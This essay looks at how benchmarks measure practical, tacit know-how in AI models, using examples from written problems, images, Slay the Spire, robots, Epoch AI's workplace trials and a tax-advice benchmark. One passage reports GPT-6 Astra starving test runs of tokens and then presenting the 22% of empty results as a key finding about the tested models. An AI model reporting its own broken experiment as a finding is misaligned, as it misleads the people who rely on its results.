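Whoever writes a problem down solves part of it by choosing which details to mention. A man who comes home with a shopping bag in each hand and his key in his back pocket sees a door, a doormat, a hedge and perhaps a neighbour. He has to work out for himself that his hands and his pocket matter. The written problem mentions the bags, the key and the pocket, and leaves out the hedge.

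Multiple-choice questions give away even more. The car wash question offers walking and driving as options, so the solver doesn't have to think of them. SimpleBench lists six answers, one of which must be right, and an unexpected option can alert the solver to something they overlooked.

A written problem can leave an important step to the solver, as the car wash question does, so it can test whether the solver works out what the stated facts require. It is much worse at testing whether the solver would have noticed those facts without being told them. Adding irrelevant details helps only a little, because the writer still has to mention the relevant ones.

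In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Wagner and Robert Sternberg developed written tests of what they called tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people pick up at work without anyone teaching it directly. People read descriptions of situations at work and rated several possible responses to each. In later versions, they scored well if their ratings were close to those of experts in the field. Wagner and Sternberg reported that scores were related to success at work but only weakly related to scores on a conventional test of verbal reasoning.

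The psychologist Linda Gottfredson disputed this in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (2003). She argued that the evidence came from a few small studies, often of people already selected for ability, and was too weak to show a practical intelligence separate from general intelligence. Selecting people this way can hide a relationship. Among professional basketball players, for instance, height may predict scoring only weakly because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, reasoning ability may seem to matter little for practical know-how if everyone in the study reasons well.

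Gottfredson's objection applies to language models too, since benchmarks for different abilities often rank them in a similar order. A tester would have to show that scores for practical know-how predict other results, such as how well a model handles unfamiliar practical work, better than a general test does.

Such tests also measure whether someone recognises a good response, which is easier than producing one. A new manager may agree with the experts that it is best to speak privately to an employee who keeps missing deadlines, and then handle the conversation badly. Language models have a further advantage, because people have published a lot of advice about managing employees. A high score might show that the model had learned what experts say, which is what the test is meant to measure, but this knowledge would not be tacit in the sense of seldom being written down.

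### Pictures, games and robots

A picture can show a scene without listing the facts that matter, but the question about it may still point them out. One question in *Humanity's First Exam* shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Because the question mentions steam, the solver has to see it but doesn't have to realise that it's important.

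Models have difficulty with this kind of visual perception. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to perceptual errors, most often misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting. People did best on the visual questions and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while the models did worst on the visual questions. Longer reasoning also helped much less on the visual questions, raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reliability by only 3 points, compared with 42 on mathematical and rule-following tasks.

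These errors complicate testing practical skill with pictures. Epoch AI describes an informal test in which staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then gave models the instruction manual and asked them to find the step in which each part first appears. The best model scored around 40%. Light trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour, but there was no strong human baseline. A model that failed may have understood how furniture goes together but mistaken one wooden panel for another.

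A tester could separate perception errors from reasoning errors by asking the model to describe the scene before giving it the problem. Suppose a photograph shows the man at his door with both hands full. If the model includes this in its description but then suggests that he take the key out of his pocket, it identified the relevant fact but didn't use it. If it describes one hand as free, the error started with perception. The description should come first because the problem itself would draw attention to his hands.

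Video games test a model over many decisions, and a new game limits how much the model can recall. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test based on the strategy card game *Slay the Spire*, which models play by clicking on the screen. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. Since the game is nearly ten years old and the models know a lot about it, the researchers also used a sequel released in 2026. Astra won 35% of its games at the sequel's hardest difficulty.

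The hardest setting is easier in the sequel, so Astra's higher score there doesn't mean that it plays the new game better. The score still suggests that Astra wasn't relying only on remembered advice about the original. The best human players win an estimated 85% of games at the hardest setting of the original and about 95% in the sequel. They are experts, so we can't learn much from this comparison about problems that almost anyone can solve.

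The 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, reports that robots succeed in 12% of household tasks. That figure alone doesn't measure how well robots understand housework, because they also have to see and act. A robot that drops a plate and one that puts a wet plate in with the dry ones have both failed, but only the second may have misunderstood the task.

One way to tell these failures apart would be to replace the robot's body with a person who follows the model's instructions exactly, adding nothing from their own experience, while the model watches through a camera. If the plates ended up clean and in the right cupboard, the robot's failures were probably motor failures. The person would have to follow bad instructions too. This would be hard, because most people would dry a plate without thinking, even if the instructions left that step out.

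### Unwritten rules at work

Workplaces also depend on knowledge that people seldom write down, such as how much detail a chart should have or when to tell a client something they didn't ask about. Many tests of AI at work leave this out. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three such tests and finds that their tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. High scores on them would therefore not mean that a model could do a whole job.

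Epoch AI tried to test something closer to real work by giving six models 11 tasks based on what its own staff do, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model received about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

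*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that staff would have to meet. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment or learning from examples. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those newer models and four others, and again none met the standard for employees.

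One failure in the October trial does look like a missed unwritten rule. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. A house style is partly tacit in Polanyi's sense, because designers learn much of it by looking at examples and may find it hard to put into words. But Fable 5.1 also did badly on the visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, so it may have learned that charts should be simple but failed to detect that its own was cluttered.

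GPT-6 Astra made a different kind of mistake while running an experiment on other models. It gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Any guide to experiments would warn against this, so the mistake probably didn't come from not knowing an unwritten rule. It is also evidence, though from only one case, against the idea that models will usually catch their own slips during larger tasks.

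The trial was not designed to trace failures to unwritten rules, and its 65% is easy to misread. The 100% mark is a standard for acceptable work, not a score that employees achieved on their first attempt. Hong and colleagues also removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Removing tasks that a model can usually do lowers its average, as retiring solved questions does in a written test.

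A tax example shows more directly how an AI answer can miss an unwritten requirement. In *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark from Surge AI, a company that sells training data, a client called Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. To qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, she must have lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly told her that she would qualify on either date, but it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027.

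The tax rule is written down, and the agent applied it correctly to both dates. But it missed that sales often fall through or take longer than planned, so a good adviser would mention the deadline without being asked. Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that such work is hard for models, and one example can't show how often they make this mistake.

A tester could find out whether an unwritten rule was the problem by writing it down. Half of the runs would include an extra instruction, such as "tell the client about any deadline she could miss if her plans change". If the agent mentioned August 2027 only in those runs, it had enough tax knowledge to find the deadline but lacked the rule that an adviser should mention it. The tester would also need a client with no such deadline, to check that the instruction didn't just make the agent warn everyone.
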